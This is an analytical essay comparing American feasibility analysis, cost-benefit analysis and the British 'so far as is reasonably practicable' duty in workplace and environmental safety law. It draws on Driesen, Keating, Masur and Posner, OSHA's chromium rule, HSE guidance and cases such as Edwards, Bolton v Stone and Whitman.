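The rule also protects industries that society could easily do without, because OSHA's test doesn't depend on how important an industry's products are. A novelty ornament trade that exposed its workers to the same risk as oil refining would receive the same protection. Keating's defence covers the ornament trade only if saving its workers' jobs is enough to justify the danger.

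The owners' losses cannot justify limiting safety duties to what the industry can survive. Keating distinguishes harms, which impair a person's basic abilities, from ordinary losses such as a failed business. A businessman may fairly drive a rival into bankruptcy but may not break the rival's finger, even though most people would prefer the broken finger. If bankruptcy is only a loss, it is hard to see how avoiding it could justify a significant risk of death. The case for sparing the industry has to rest on its workers or on people who need what it makes. Driesen adds that consumers can suffer more from closures than from ordinary compliance costs, because a product may disappear or the remaining firms may raise prices when they face less competition. Both concerns are weaker if people can easily buy a substitute.

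A government could also prevent some closures by paying for the precaution itself. In Driesen's example, $10m would save 10,000 jobs, or only $1,000 a job. Spreading that sum over all taxpayers would barely affect anyone, so by Driesen's own principle the government ought to pay and save both the worker's life and the industry. Because a legislature can raise the money and a safety regulator cannot, the argument for the survival limit is a better reason to restrict what regulators may do alone than for a whole society to accept the deaths.

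Driesen takes a similar position. He argues that Congress told agencies to presume that widespread closures are unacceptable because it did not want them making such difficult choices without guidance. He adds that Congress remains free to impose stricter duties for particular substances. He also concedes to Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, the feasibility rule's leading critics, that the concentration principle does not settle the choice between preventing closures and fully protecting life. This is one of the main reasons his support for the rule is qualified.

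### What workers lose when a plant closes

Driesen argues that losing a job harms people beyond the lost wages. They also lose contact with colleagues, part of their identity, and the sense that hard work gives them some control over their lives. He cites research in which people who had lost jobs continued to report lower well-being after they found new ones. A year or two without work can also use up savings a family had set aside for a child's education.

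Masur and Posner see these costs as temporary at most, and say that a company closing one plant might move its workers to another. Driesen responds with three surveys by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, covering 2001 to 2007, in which plant closures accounted for between 43% and 49% of job losses among long-term employees. He adds that a transfer does not help workers who cannot move. The surveys are good evidence that closures cost many people their jobs, but they do not measure how badly those people fared afterwards, and Driesen gives no estimate of lost earnings, time out of work or damage to health. His evidence supports treating mass job loss as a serious harm, but a regulator could not use it to work out how many lost jobs would be as bad as one death.

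A government can reduce the harm of job losses by replacing lost wages and retraining workers for new jobs, but it cannot give them back their old workplace or the friends they made there. Still, much of the damage from losing a job can be repaired, unlike death. By Keating's own reasoning, job losses should therefore be a weaker excuse for leaving people in danger wherever a government is willing to compensate the workers.

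Driesen cites a 2002 study by Richard Morgenstern and colleagues for the claim that environmental regulation has, on the whole, slightly increased employment. He suggests that the feasibility rule may be part of the reason, because it discourages agencies from issuing the rules most likely to close plants. If so, past regulation is a poor guide to how many jobs would be lost without a survival limit.

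Regulators also have to decide how many closures are too many. When EPA regulated air and water pollution from 158 pulp and paper mills, it chose an option that it expected to close two mills, and rejected stricter options that would have closed four or nine. Driesen admits that the legal standard of avoiding "widespread" closures does not settle such a case, and suggests that legislators could set a figure, such as 10% of plants. Nine closures would have been less than 6% of the mills, so under that threshold EPA would have had to choose the strictest option.

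## The case for stopping when costs exceed benefits

Under the cost-benefit rule, EPA would have counted the losses from paper mill closures among the costs of each option and compared the total with the harm that option prevented, without having to decide how many closures were too many. In *Against Feasibility Analysis*, Masur and Posner (2010) reject the feasibility rule because they think it produces both too much and too little regulation. Driesen, who wrote his qualified defence of the feasibility rule as a reply to them, argues that most of the defects they found also affect cost-benefit analysis.

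### Diminishing returns

The best argument for the cost-benefit rule is that money spent past its stopping point could prevent more harm somewhere else. OSHA's figures for hexavalent chromium show how quickly the return on safety spending can fall. *Occupational Exposure to Hexavalent Chromium* (2006) cut the limit from 52 micrograms per cubic metre of air to 5. The table gives the costs and benefits of the six limits OSHA considered, as Driesen reports them. The last two columns show what each limit adds to the one above it, using the lowest cost estimates and the highest benefit estimates.

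| Limit (micrograms) | Cost | Benefits | Added cost | Added benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $109m–112m | $13m–288m | $109m | $288m |
| 10 | $165m–170m | $25m–584m | $56m | $296m |
| 5 | $273m–282m | $36m–896m | $108m | $312m |
| 1 | $552m–570m | $53m–1,382m | $279m | $486m |
| 0.5 | $996m–1,033m | $57m–1,496m | $444m | $114m |
| 0.25 | $1,762m–1,815m | $60m–1,587m | $766m | $91m |

Going from 0.5 to 0.25 micrograms would cost another $766m and add only $91m in benefits. The first step, from 52 to 20 micrograms, would bring about three times as much benefit for a seventh of the cost. If another industry could reduce a hazard as cheaply as that first step, spending the $766m there would prevent far more illness and death.

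However, the money saved does not automatically go to safety elsewhere. OSHA cannot order electroplaters to pay for ventilation in someone else's factory, and a company that avoids an expensive rule may simply pay its shareholders more. Supporters of the cost-benefit rule can answer that workers may prefer the money. Suppose a control costs $4,000 per worker and each worker values the extra safety at $1,000. Both sides would be better off if the employer left out the control and raised each worker's pay by $2,000. But the rule does not require the employer to raise pay, and without the raise, workers bear the risk while someone else keeps the savings.

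The best-known legal version of the rule comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a negligence case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the employee in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the loss if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner is negligent for not taking a precaution if B is less than P times L. For example, if there is a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss, the owner should pay up to $1,000 to eliminate it. Hand did not estimate these values for the barge, but he thought the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

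Most precautions reduce a risk without eliminating it, so P has to be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm. When regulators apply the formula to one precaution at a time, it gives the same result as the cost-benefit rule.

### Rich industries and poor ones

Masur and Posner mainly object that the feasibility rule ties safety to profits, so it requires too much of rich industries and too little of poor ones, as in the worked example, where only the profit changed. In *Against Feasibility Analysis*, a Volokh Conspiracy blog post about the paper, Posner called the approach "conceptually confused and economically incoherent" and thought it should appeal to neither supporters nor opponents of regulation.

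Driesen replies that the two critics assume what they set out to prove. They define over-regulation as regulation whose costs exceed its benefits, and under-regulation as a failure to regulate when the benefits would exceed the costs. Someone who rejects the cost-benefit rule has no reason to accept either definition.

Driesen's argument about widely spread costs is a good answer to the complaint about over-regulation, because it can justify precautions that fail a cost-benefit test. It is a much weaker answer to the complaint about under-regulation. Workers in a poor industry get less protection than workers who face the same danger in a rich one, which is troubling for both fairness and efficiency. The lower standard may still be right if closing the poor industry would do more harm than the deaths the standard allows, but the feasibility rule does not require anyone to check. Driesen shares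 the concern that agencies might under-regulate very harmful substances.

Masur and Posner also claim that the rule has no moral basis. In a passage Keating quotes, they write that it reflects neither deontological thinking, which concerns duties and rights, nor welfarism, which judges policies by their effect on people's well-being. Driesen's and Keating's arguments for strict precautions show that this claim is overstated, though it is more persuasive against the survival limit.

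### Closures and jobs

Masur and Posner argue that regulators who care about jobs should count lost jobs rather than plant closures, because a company can lay off workers and keep the plant open. Driesen accepts that some job losses happen without closures, but he thinks regulators would find those harder to predict, because a company with higher costs might cut wages, profits or dividends instead of jobs. Closures are also more likely to put people out of work permanently, since starting a new plant is much harder than expanding production at one that is still open.

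The critics' case study of EPA's pulp and paper rule supports them here. According to Driesen, predicted job losses rose steeply under the stricter options that EPA rejected, which may have influenced its choice. A count of closed mills would not have shown this, because it counts a mill with 50 workers the same as one with 1,000. Agencies can avoid the problem by estimating both closures and job losses, as Driesen says they usually do.

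The cost-benefit rule would not have settled EPA's choice either, since the costs of all three options fell within the range of plausible benefits. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Cost Estimates of the Cluster Rule*, a later review of the same regulation, found that EPA had overestimated capital costs by 30% to 100%, an error large enough to distort the result under either rule. Cleaner technology and flexible ways to comply partly explain the overestimate, but so do shutdowns and consolidations, so lower spending did not always mean that compliance was easy.

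Masur and Posner say that a cost-benefit analysis can easily include the hardship of losing a job. Driesen answers that regulators would then have to predict closures anyway, so they would need a feasibility analysis, with all its difficulties, plus an estimate of the benefits. He is right, but needing a feasibility analysis doesn't justify the feasibility rule. A regulator using the cost-benefit rule could predict that a standard would close ten plants and still decide it was worth it. The feasibility rule does not allow that choice once closures are widespread.

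### Which rule gives clearer instructions

Masur and Posner consider the feasibility rule vague and say cost-benefit analysis makes decisions cheaper through "the magic of quantification". Driesen uses their chromium case study against them. On the lowest benefit estimates, none of the six limits was worth its cost. On the highest estimates, every limit except the strictest was worth its cost, and a limit of 1 microgram had the largest net benefit, about $830m. Masur and Posner could say only that the best limit was probably between 1 and 10 micrograms.

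The feasibility rule more clearly supported a limit of 5 micrograms, the lowest OSHA considered feasible. OSHA expected few plants, if any, to close at that limit. Driesen notes that in many other cases agencies expect no closures and can choose the strictest option.

He also finds the critics unclear about which cost-benefit test they want. Early in their paper, they accept any regulation whose benefits exceed its costs. On the highest chromium estimates, that test would have allowed OSHA to choose any of five limits from 20 micrograms down to 0.5. Later they criticise OSHA for not choosing the limit with the greatest net benefit, a much more demanding test. Their argument needs the second test, because a regulator can work out where to stop only by comparing the costs and benefits of each further precaution.

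The monetary value placed on a life is also uncertain. Driesen reports that studies of the extra pay for dangerous jobs could justify a value as low as $2.6m if analysts looked only at non-union workers, or as high as $42.3m if they looked at women in unions. In the worked example, the cost-benefit duty would end after control 1 at the lower value and extend to control 4 at the higher one. Analysts never put a price on some harms. For example, OSHA expected the new chromium limit to substantially reduce damage to workers' nasal tissue, but could not quantify the risks of illnesses other than cancer.

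Driesen is therefore right about clarity, at least for these two case studies, but a clear instruction can still be a bad one. The wide range of benefits showed that OSHA did not know whether the limit was worth its cost. That uncertainty matters, and a feasibility analysis produces a firmer answer partly because it leaves out the comparison of costs and benefits.

### New technology and the order of rules

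The critics also object that agencies using the feasibility rule concentrate on existing technology, so that if no existing control is good enough, the agency has to accept a weak standard or ban the substance. Driesen replies that any cost estimate requires a decision about future technology, and that disagreement over innovation is one of the main reasons economists differ so widely on the cost of cutting greenhouse gas emissions. The feasibility rule may even have an advantage, because a regulator can sometimes show that a new control will not ruin an industry without knowing exactly what it will cost, whereas a cost-benefit analysis needs a reasonably precise price. OSHA's silica rule, which gave hydraulic fracturing companies five years to develop better controls, suggests that the feasibility rule does not always tie regulators to existing technology.

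Another objection is that the result depends on which regulation comes first. An industry might be able to afford $100m of safety spending before it fails. If regulators first impose a $90m rule on fumes, a later $20m rule on dust becomes infeasible, even if the dust kills more people. If the dust rule had come first, the fumes rule would have been infeasible instead.

Driesen responds with an invented example about power plants and factories that kill fish when they draw in river water. In a badly polluted river, a $100m rule might save only five million fish worth $10 each, so its benefits would be half its cost. After twenty years of pollution control, the river has many more fish, and the same rule saves 20 million, worth $200m. A cost-benefit test would reject the protection when the river was at its worst and approve it after the river had recovered.

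He adds a real case in which the order of regulations affected which benefits EPA counted. Equipment that removes mercury from power plant emissions also removes fine particles, which cause tens of thousands of deaths a year. The George W. Bush administration issued a rule on particles and other common pollutants before its mercury rule, so EPA credited the mercury rule only with the additional benefits of reducing mercury.

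These examples show that both rules depend on timing, but they don't support Driesen's claim that the cost-benefit rule is worse. In the river example, the benefits did change. Once the earlier regulation had removed the particles, counting the same lives again would have been a mistake. An agency could reduce the dependence on timing under either rule by assessing related regulations together.

### Industry boundaries and the asbestos ban

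A regulator can also change the result of a feasibility analysis by redefining the industry. A struggling trade that could block a standard if considered alone may not do so as part of a broad category. The Third Circuit's *Pub Citizen Health v. OSHA* records that OSHA proposed a chromium limit of 1 microgram in 2004 before it settled on 5. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had asked for 0.25. It argued in its *Post-Hearing Comments on OSHA's Proposed Hexavalent Chromium Rule* that electroplating and welding were the only significant industries where affordability was even remotely in doubt.

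OSHA set the same limit for every industry, so the financially weakest industry could limit protection for workers in the others. The court allowed this, partly because OSHA had consistently used uniform limits. Masur and Posner's objection is serious here, since a worker's protection may depend on the finances of an unrelated industry.

Driesen argues that cost-benefit analysis has the same weakness, and cites the Fifth Circuit's decision in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). EPA had decided to phase out most products containing asbestos. Across the industry, the phase-out would cost $450m to $800m and save 148 or 202 lives, depending on the estimate. That was about $2m to $4m per life, which most supporters of cost-benefit analysis would accept. But the court criticised EPA for spending $43m to $76m per life, a figure that covered only asbestos pipe, where the ban would cost $128m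 to $227m and save three people.

The asbestos example is a weaker objection to the cost-benefit rule than it appears, because the rule requires a separate judgment on each precaution, and banning asbestos pipe was a different precaution from banning other asbestos products. The pipe ban accounted for more than a quarter of the total cost but no more than about 2% of the lives saved. Assessing pipe separately revealed this difference and pointed to an easy solution, exempting pipe and banning the rest. The feasibility rule gives regulators no similar guidance on how finely to divide an industry.

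Even so, the court struck down the regulation and required EPA to analyse the costs and benefits of every option. Driesen cites scholars who found that EPA then largely stopped using its main power to restrict toxic substances, and he notes that EPA had not banned any chemicals since the decision. If so, the demand for better analysis reduced protection far more than a pipe exemption would have.

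Masur and Posner's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Judicial Role* (2018) defends the asbestos decision, arguing that EPA's analysis was seriously defective. Almost every other scholar who has written about the decision condemns it. Masur and Posner compare a judge to a chief executive assessing a specialist's proposal for a new drug. The executive may know little about the drug's side effects but can still check a forecast of costs and revenues, even when some figures are little better than guesses. Written estimates also let the company find out later who predicted well. Without numbers, a regulator can defend almost any pollution rule by saying that pollution is harmful.

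Masur and Posner argue that this scrutiny does not favour industry, because an administration that wants to repeal a valuable regulation would have to show that repeal does more good than harm. That requirement is an important protection, but it works only if the agency counts the regulation's benefits. EPA's 2026 decision to stop assigning a dollar value to the deaths that some of its air rules prevent makes it much harder to check whether a repeal meets that requirement.

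Rothschild (2024) argues that Congress's 2016 amendments to the toxic substances law failed to fix the underlying problems, and that the difficulties behind the failed asbestos ban still hamper EPA. Rothschild also thinks that other methods of deciding when to regulate need similar information, expertise and value judgments. OSHA's defeat over its rule for 428 substances supports this view, since the feasibility test also required a detailed study of each substance.

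### Unknown probabilities and very large losses

Hand's formula requires a probability, and for some dangers nobody has a reliable one. Suppose an accident would cause $1 trillion in losses, and a $50m precaution would eliminate the risk for a year. If the yearly chance of the accident is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $1bn, far more than the precaution costs. If the chance is 1 in a million, the expected loss is only $1m, and the precaution costs fifty times that. Experts who cannot tell which probability is right cannot use the formula to decide whether the company owes the precaution.

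Reversing the calculation gives the probability of an accident that would justify the cost, which here is 1 in 20,000 a year. This is useful if everyone agrees that the true probability is well above or well below that figure. If they disagree, the regulator needs another way to decide, such as requiring the company to prove that the risk is low enough.

Very large losses also make the expected loss hard to estimate. If each accident on a list of possible accidents is ten times as costly as the one before but one-fifth as likely, it adds twice as much to the expected loss, so the total depends mainly on where the analyst ends the list. Climate economics has a milder version of this problem. Driesen cites estimates that warming of 2 to 3 degrees Celsius would cost between nothing and 3% of economic output, and that 5 to 6 degrees would cost 5% to 10%. He adds that most of the models leave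 out biodiversity loss.

The value of a statistical life is also a poor guide to such cases, because it reflects small individual risks. Multiplying it by a million deaths leaves out the collapse of the institutions that survivors would depend on. The formula also treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people as equal to the certain death of 1,000. A society could reasonably pay more to avoid the first, from which it might never recover.

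Masur and Posner accept that quantification is sometimes impossible or pointless. Their argument for writing down rough estimates is also weaker for rare disasters, because later experience may not show whether an estimate was right. If a company puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 20,000 and then operates safely for ten years, that record would have been almost as likely if the true chance were 1 in 1,000.

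## The British duty to do what is reasonably practicable

British law makes the company that creates a risk responsible for dealing with uncertainty about its size. Section 2(1) of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires every employer to ensure its employees' health, safety and welfare "so far as is reasonably practicable". Breaking this duty is a crime (European Court of Justice, *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom*, 2007). An employer can avoid conviction only by showing that it did everything reasonably practicable.

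The British duty applies to all employers from the start. In the United States, OSHA must find a significant risk and show that the industry can afford to reduce it before imposing a health standard. If the evidence on costs is poor, American workers may get no new limit, whereas a British employer must still justify leaving out a precaution.

### The test in *Edwards*

The accepted meaning of "reasonably practicable" predates the Act and comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine owner could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith held that the phrase means less than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". It has met its duty only if it shows that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate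 to the risk, which must be insignificant by comparison.

HSE calls *Edwards* the key case and notes that the courts have given little other guidance. Lord Justice Tucker also said in that case that cost should carry less weight as the risk grows. HSE takes this to mean that a company facing a large risk must accept a higher ratio of cost to benefit than one facing a small risk, though no court has ruled on that reading.

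Inspectors rarely calculate the ratio. They usually compare a company's precautions with relevant good practice, meaning standards that HSE has accepted as satisfying the law. A practice does not qualify merely because it is common in an industry, and HSE tells its new staff that a stricter practice does not become compulsory just because a few companies have adopted it. The full comparison of cost and risk is mainly for new technologies, major hazards and other cases where good practice is not enough to decide what is reasonably practicable.

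### Three bands of risk

*Edwards* does not address whether some risks are unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce them. HSE's answer originated in the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, whose leader, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of nuclear risk. HSE later extended the approach to other industries, and its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets out the three risk bands it still uses.

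| Band | Yearly risk of death for a worker | Yearly risk of death for a member of the public | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
| Tolerable if ALARP | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1 million | Take every precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate |
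| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 1 million | Usually nothing further, though the legal duty continues |

The top band works much like a safe-level rule, because the activity's benefits normally cannot justify the risk. The gross disproportion rule applies to the other bands. The boundaries come from HSE policy rather than the Act, and HSE describes them as guidelines to apply with common sense. The limit for the public is ten times stricter than the limit for workers because it covers people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society".

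The limit for workers is not very demanding. A risk of 1 in 1,000 a year adds up to about 45 deaths per 1,000 workers over a 45-year career, almost exactly the number OSHA expected at its new silica limit. HSE acknowledges that its upper limits rarely matter in practice. In 1999/2000, the yearly risk of a fatal accident was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and related work. Nearly all the pressure to reduce risk in such industries therefore comes from the duty in the middle band.

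HSE has a separate limit for large accidents. It regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Public concern can also lead to strict controls where the individual risk is low. After four young people died canoeing at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities for young people, even though such deaths had been rare.

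Outright bans are uncommon. One covers 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that can pass straight from solid to vapour, which makes exposure very hard to control. Regulations prohibited its manufacture and use in 1967, and HSE still considered the ban justified in 2001 because companies had good alternatives.

### Calculating gross disproportion

Nuclear inspectors start from a ratio of three only for risks to workers. For risks to the public, according to HSE, they start from two where the risk is low and ten where it is high. Inspectors of major chemical and offshore hazards use similar rules of thumb.

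HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* applies the highest of these ratios to a chemical plant that might explode. The yearly chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 and the plant will run for another 25 years, so the total chance is about 1 in 4,000. HSE multiplies the number of casualties by the 2003 value of preventing each one, then by this total chance.

| Harm | People | Value of preventing one case | Expected benefit over 25 years |
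|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | 360 | | £9,283 |

Under the cost-benefit rule, the company would have to spend up to £9,283 to eliminate the danger. HSE thinks a ratio above ten is unlikely even for such a serious accident, so it multiplies the total by ten and concludes that the company might reasonably have to spend about £93,000. A safety system costing £50,000 would fail a cost-benefit test, but the company would probably have to install it unless it could justify a ratio below about 5.4.

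The sum may seem small for an accident that could kill 20 people, and it depends heavily on the estimated chance of an explosion. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000 a year, the limit would rise to about £930,000. HSE warns that some inputs could be wrong by a factor of three or more. To make a convincing case, the company must therefore exceed the permitted ratio by at least that margin, unless it has already used the most pessimistic estimate. This requirement helps with unreliable probabilities because the company cannot benefit from choosing an optimistic figure within a plausible range.

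The monetary value of a life matters as much as the ratio. Three times £1,336,800 is about £4m, or roughly $6.5m at the exchange rates of the time, which is close to EPA's recommended value of $7.4m in 2006 dollars after allowing for inflation. A British employer applying a ratio of three might therefore have had to spend no more to save a worker's life than an American cost-benefit test would have required. HSE doubles the value for deaths from cancer, though.

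HSE's guidance is less clear about where the comparison should begin. Inspectors should normally compare each option with the company's present situation. The company must then choose the option or combination that leaves the least risk, provided its cost is not grossly disproportionate. In the invented industry with 25 deaths a year, the duty ended after control 3 when each control was assessed separately. But all five controls together cost less than their total benefits, so the guidance, taken literally, could require all five, including the last, which costs $100m to save one life.

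An industry that had already installed the first three controls could refuse the other two, which together cost seven times their benefit. It would be strange if a careless industry owed its workers more than a careful one just because it started later. Assessing each control separately avoids this and is the more sensible reading of the duty, since *Edwards* concerns the measures needed to avert a particular risk.

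### Whether a company can afford it

Under HSE's guidance, when inspectors assess what a precaution costs, it is "not a legitimate factor" that the company cannot afford it or that a project would no longer be profitable. Inspectors also cannot consider the company's size or financial position. HSE's reason is that competitors should face the same requirements. The US Senate committee raised a similar concern in 1970, when it complained that careless employers were undercutting responsible ones.

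This is a regulator's interpretation, and HSE accepts that the courts make the final decision. But the British government took the same position before the European Court of Justice, arguing that national courts assess the circumstances objectively, without considering the employer's finances. A company's finances do matter after a conviction, when, according to HSE, the fine should reflect how much the offender can pay.

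Suppose a machine guard costs each workshop in a trade £30,000 a year and prevents injuries worth £15,000. The cost is only twice the benefit, so the British duty would normally require every workshop to install the guard. A workshop earning £500,000 a year can easily afford it, but one earning £20,000 may have to close. The American feasibility rule might also let the poorer workshop fail. But if every workshop earned only £20,000, OSHA could not impose a requirement that would destroy the trade, whereas the British duty would still apply and the whole trade could close.

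A company cannot avoid this result by arguing that its total cost is too high. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which regulates railway safety, tells its inspectors to judge gross disproportion for each activity. If a £5,000 precaution is proportionate for one piece of equipment, a company with 1,000 similar pieces must spend £5m. This is also consistent with the cost-benefit rule, because the total benefit grows with the total cost. The total cost matters only under a rule that considers what the company or industry can afford.

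The calculation also leaves out most of what other people lose when a company closes. Under HSE's checklist, a company may count its own costs, including production lost while it installs a precaution or because a machine then runs more slowly, but not costs to anyone else. The calculation therefore excludes the workers' lost jobs, which Driesen considers a strong reason to avoid widespread closures. This omission is tolerable for a single workshop, whose workers may find similar jobs nearby, but serious if the whole trade is about to disappear.

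HSE applies the same restriction to some effects on safety. A rail operator does not have to consider whether higher fares would lead passengers to drive instead, which may be more dangerous, because it cannot control how people choose to travel. HSE leaves such questions to the government. An operator would struggle to predict road deaths, but a precaution that passes HSE's test could still increase deaths overall if nobody in government checks.

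Several features of the system make the duty less likely to ruin a company than the rule alone suggests. HSE agrees good practice through discussions with employers, trade associations, unions and others, so an industry can object to a standard its members could not afford. Companies may fit new controls during planned maintenance to avoid a special shutdown. Older plants can also remain riskier than new ones, because modifying existing equipment costs more and the improvement may last only a few years.

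HSE also recognises a limited exception for the nature of a business, which it expects to apply rarely. If a company could not achieve the "very essence or ethos of the business" without a particular design, HSE could not stop the business from operating by rejecting that design. The company would still have to make the design as safe as reasonably practicable. A climbing centre, for example, could presumably keep its high walls but could not refuse to buy ropes because it was short of money.

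British regulators also prevented the industry least able to reduce exposure from setting the level of protection for everyone, as it could under OSHA's uniform chromium limit. Under the system HSE described in 2001, the maximum exposure limit for a dangerous substance was the level reasonably practicable in the work where control was hardest, but every employer had to reduce exposure as far below that limit as was reasonably practicable. A factory that could cheaply achieve a tenth of the limit had to do so, even if another trade could barely meet the limit.

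### Too weak for Brussels, too strict for a British judge

The European Commission thought the British duty was too lenient on employers. A 1989 European directive required employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work". Britain and Ireland had asked for the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" during the negotiations, but the other governments refused. The Commission took Britain to the European Court of Justice in 2005 for keeping the phrase in its law.

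The Commission accepted that no workplace could be absolutely safe, but argued that employers should remain responsible for any harm to their workers except in extraordinary circumstances. British law excused them if they could prove that a precaution was grossly disproportionate. The Commission also objected to considering cost at all. The directive's preamble states that workers' safety "should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations".

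Britain replied that the directive did not demand a workplace free of risk, and that its own defence for employers was narrow. It argued that criminal penalties deter employers better than claims for damages, which employers can insure against. It also cited statistics that it had long had among the fewest workplace accidents in the European Union. Those figures suggest that the British system was not a failure overall, but they cannot show how much the gross disproportion test contributed.

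The court rejected the Commission's case in June 2007. It held that the directive did not make employers liable for accidents that were not their fault, and that the Commission had not made clear what the safety duty required beyond British law. Britain could keep its qualifier because the Commission had failed to prove its case, but the judges did not decide that gross disproportion was the right balance between cost and safety. HSE's news release *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007) presented the decision as upholding a key element of the British system, but the ruling was narrower than that suggests.

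The opposite criticism came four years later in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), which concerned knitting workers who had suffered hearing loss in noisy factories, and an older statute that also used the words "reasonably practicable". In the UK Supreme Court, Lord Mance called the requirement of gross disproportion an "unjustified gloss" on the statute, which required employers only to show that they had done what was reasonably practicable.

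The wording of the 1974 Act partly supports the criticism. Parliament did not put the word "gross" in that Act either, and a precaution could be unreasonable even if its cost is not many times its benefit. But Parliament passed the Act 25 years after *Edwards* and chose a phrase that the Court of Appeal had already interpreted. HSE has continued to apply the *Edwards* test.

In June 2025, HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, most of which date from 2001. Later that year, a British nuclear review proposed dropping "gross" from the test. Removing the word could greatly reduce what the employer has to spend, though the employer would still bear the burden of proof. If the chemical plant were excused whenever the cost exceeded the benefit, the most it would have to pay to eliminate the explosion risk would fall from about £93,000 to £9,283.

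## The case for closing an activity that cannot be made safe

Under the British duty, a company can normally carry on once it has taken the required precautions, but it must usually stop an activity in HSE's top risk band if it cannot reduce the risk. Other laws apply the same principle to particular dangers, and one of the plainest statements of that principle comes from a dispute about cricket.

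In August 1947, a cricket ball injured Bessie Stone as she stood outside her house in Cheetham, Lancashire. A batsman had hit it almost 100 yards, over a fence whose top was about 17 feet above the pitch. Stone sued the club's committee and members for failing to protect people in the road. According to the House of Lords' decision in *Bolton v Stone* (1951), clubs had played matches there since about 1864, and balls had reached the road perhaps six times in 38 years.

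The club won because the risk was very small. Lord Porter reasoned that nobody could safely fly an aeroplane or drive a car if the law imposed liability for every conceivable accident. Lord Reid also found for the club, but his test would have been harsh on a club with a more dangerous ground. Casebriefs summarises the test as requiring a court to consider how likely a ball was to hit someone and how serious the injury might be, but not how difficult the injury would be to prevent. Reid said that if a club could not play "without creating a substantial risk", cricket "should not be played there at all".

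Under this test, the club has no duty to act until the danger reaches a certain threshold, even if a higher fence would be cheap. Once the danger passes that threshold, the club must remove it or leave, whatever the cost. But a club that loses its ground can usually play somewhere else, so the remark is a better guide to closing a site than to abolishing an activity.

### Standards that leave out cost

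The Food Quality Protection Act's "reasonable certainty" test for pesticide residue works in a similar way. Keating explains that regulators can apply it without asking what compliance would cost. Because the test covers total exposure, a pesticide that seems harmless on one crop might fail if farmers used it on twenty. Even then, farmers would lose only one way of protecting their crops, and they could often switch to another.

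Air quality standards affect far more of the economy. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to limit common pollutants to levels "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". When EPA tightened its limits for ozone and particles in 1997, a group of businesses and three states argued that it should have considered the cost. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001). Justice Antonin Scalia described EPA's task as finding the highest concentration that public health can tolerate, then lowering it to leave a margin of safety.

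The businesses had pointed out that a very strict standard could damage health by closing whole industries and impoverishing the people who depended on them. Scalia accepted this as "unquestionably true", but thought Congress had dealt with the problem elsewhere in the Act by allowing regulators to consider cost when deciding how and when polluters must comply. Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes", he wrote, and he did not believe it would give EPA such an important power through a few vague words.

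Justice Stephen Breyer agreed with the result but thought the rule was less rigid than industry feared. He wrote that what counts as safe depends on context, since people accept risks from football equipment that they would not accept from drinking water. In his view, EPA could leave trivial risks alone, and a standard likely to cause more ill health than it prevented would not meet the Act's test. For example, EPA could consider claims that ground-level ozone helps prevent cataracts and skin cancer.

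Breyer's reading makes the safe-level rule much more workable, but EPA still faces the difficult decision of how much harm is acceptable, because some pollutants may do a little harm at any concentration. An administrator worried about cost could accept slightly more harm without giving cost as the reason. Under a cost-benefit rule, other people could at least check the calculation.

### Deadlines, variances and critical uses

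In 1970, Congress required every state to produce a plan for meeting the health-based air standards within three years of EPA's approval. The Senate committee wanted existing polluters either to meet the standard or to "be closed down". Union Electric, which supplied power to St Louis, had three coal-fired plants that exceeded Missouri's limits on sulphur dioxide. It said that low-sulphur coal had become too scarce and expensive, and that nobody had invented reliable equipment for removing the pollutant. The equipment on the market would cost more than $500m to install and over $120m a year to finance and run.

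Union Electric asked the courts to set aside EPA's approval of the state plan, and in *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976) the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously refused. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that Congress intended claims of infeasibility to be "wholly foreign" to EPA's decision. A state that wanted clean air by a certain date could try to force companies to develop new technology, and could accept the loss of an industry if they failed. Marshall added in a footnote that no plan is infeasible in a literal sense, because a polluter can always shut down.

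Justice Lewis Powell agreed that this was the law but doubted that Congress had thought it through, because cutting off a city's electricity could harm public health more than the pollution did. He assumed that the state or federal government would find some way to keep the plants running.

The Act already offered several forms of relief. Missouri could write easier limits for the company into its plan or grant variances, as the state had done for a year at a time. Its governor could ask EPA for a two-year extension when submitting the plan, or later for a one-year postponement if a plant was essential to national security or to public health or welfare. EPA could also give a polluter a "reasonable" time to comply before taking it to court.

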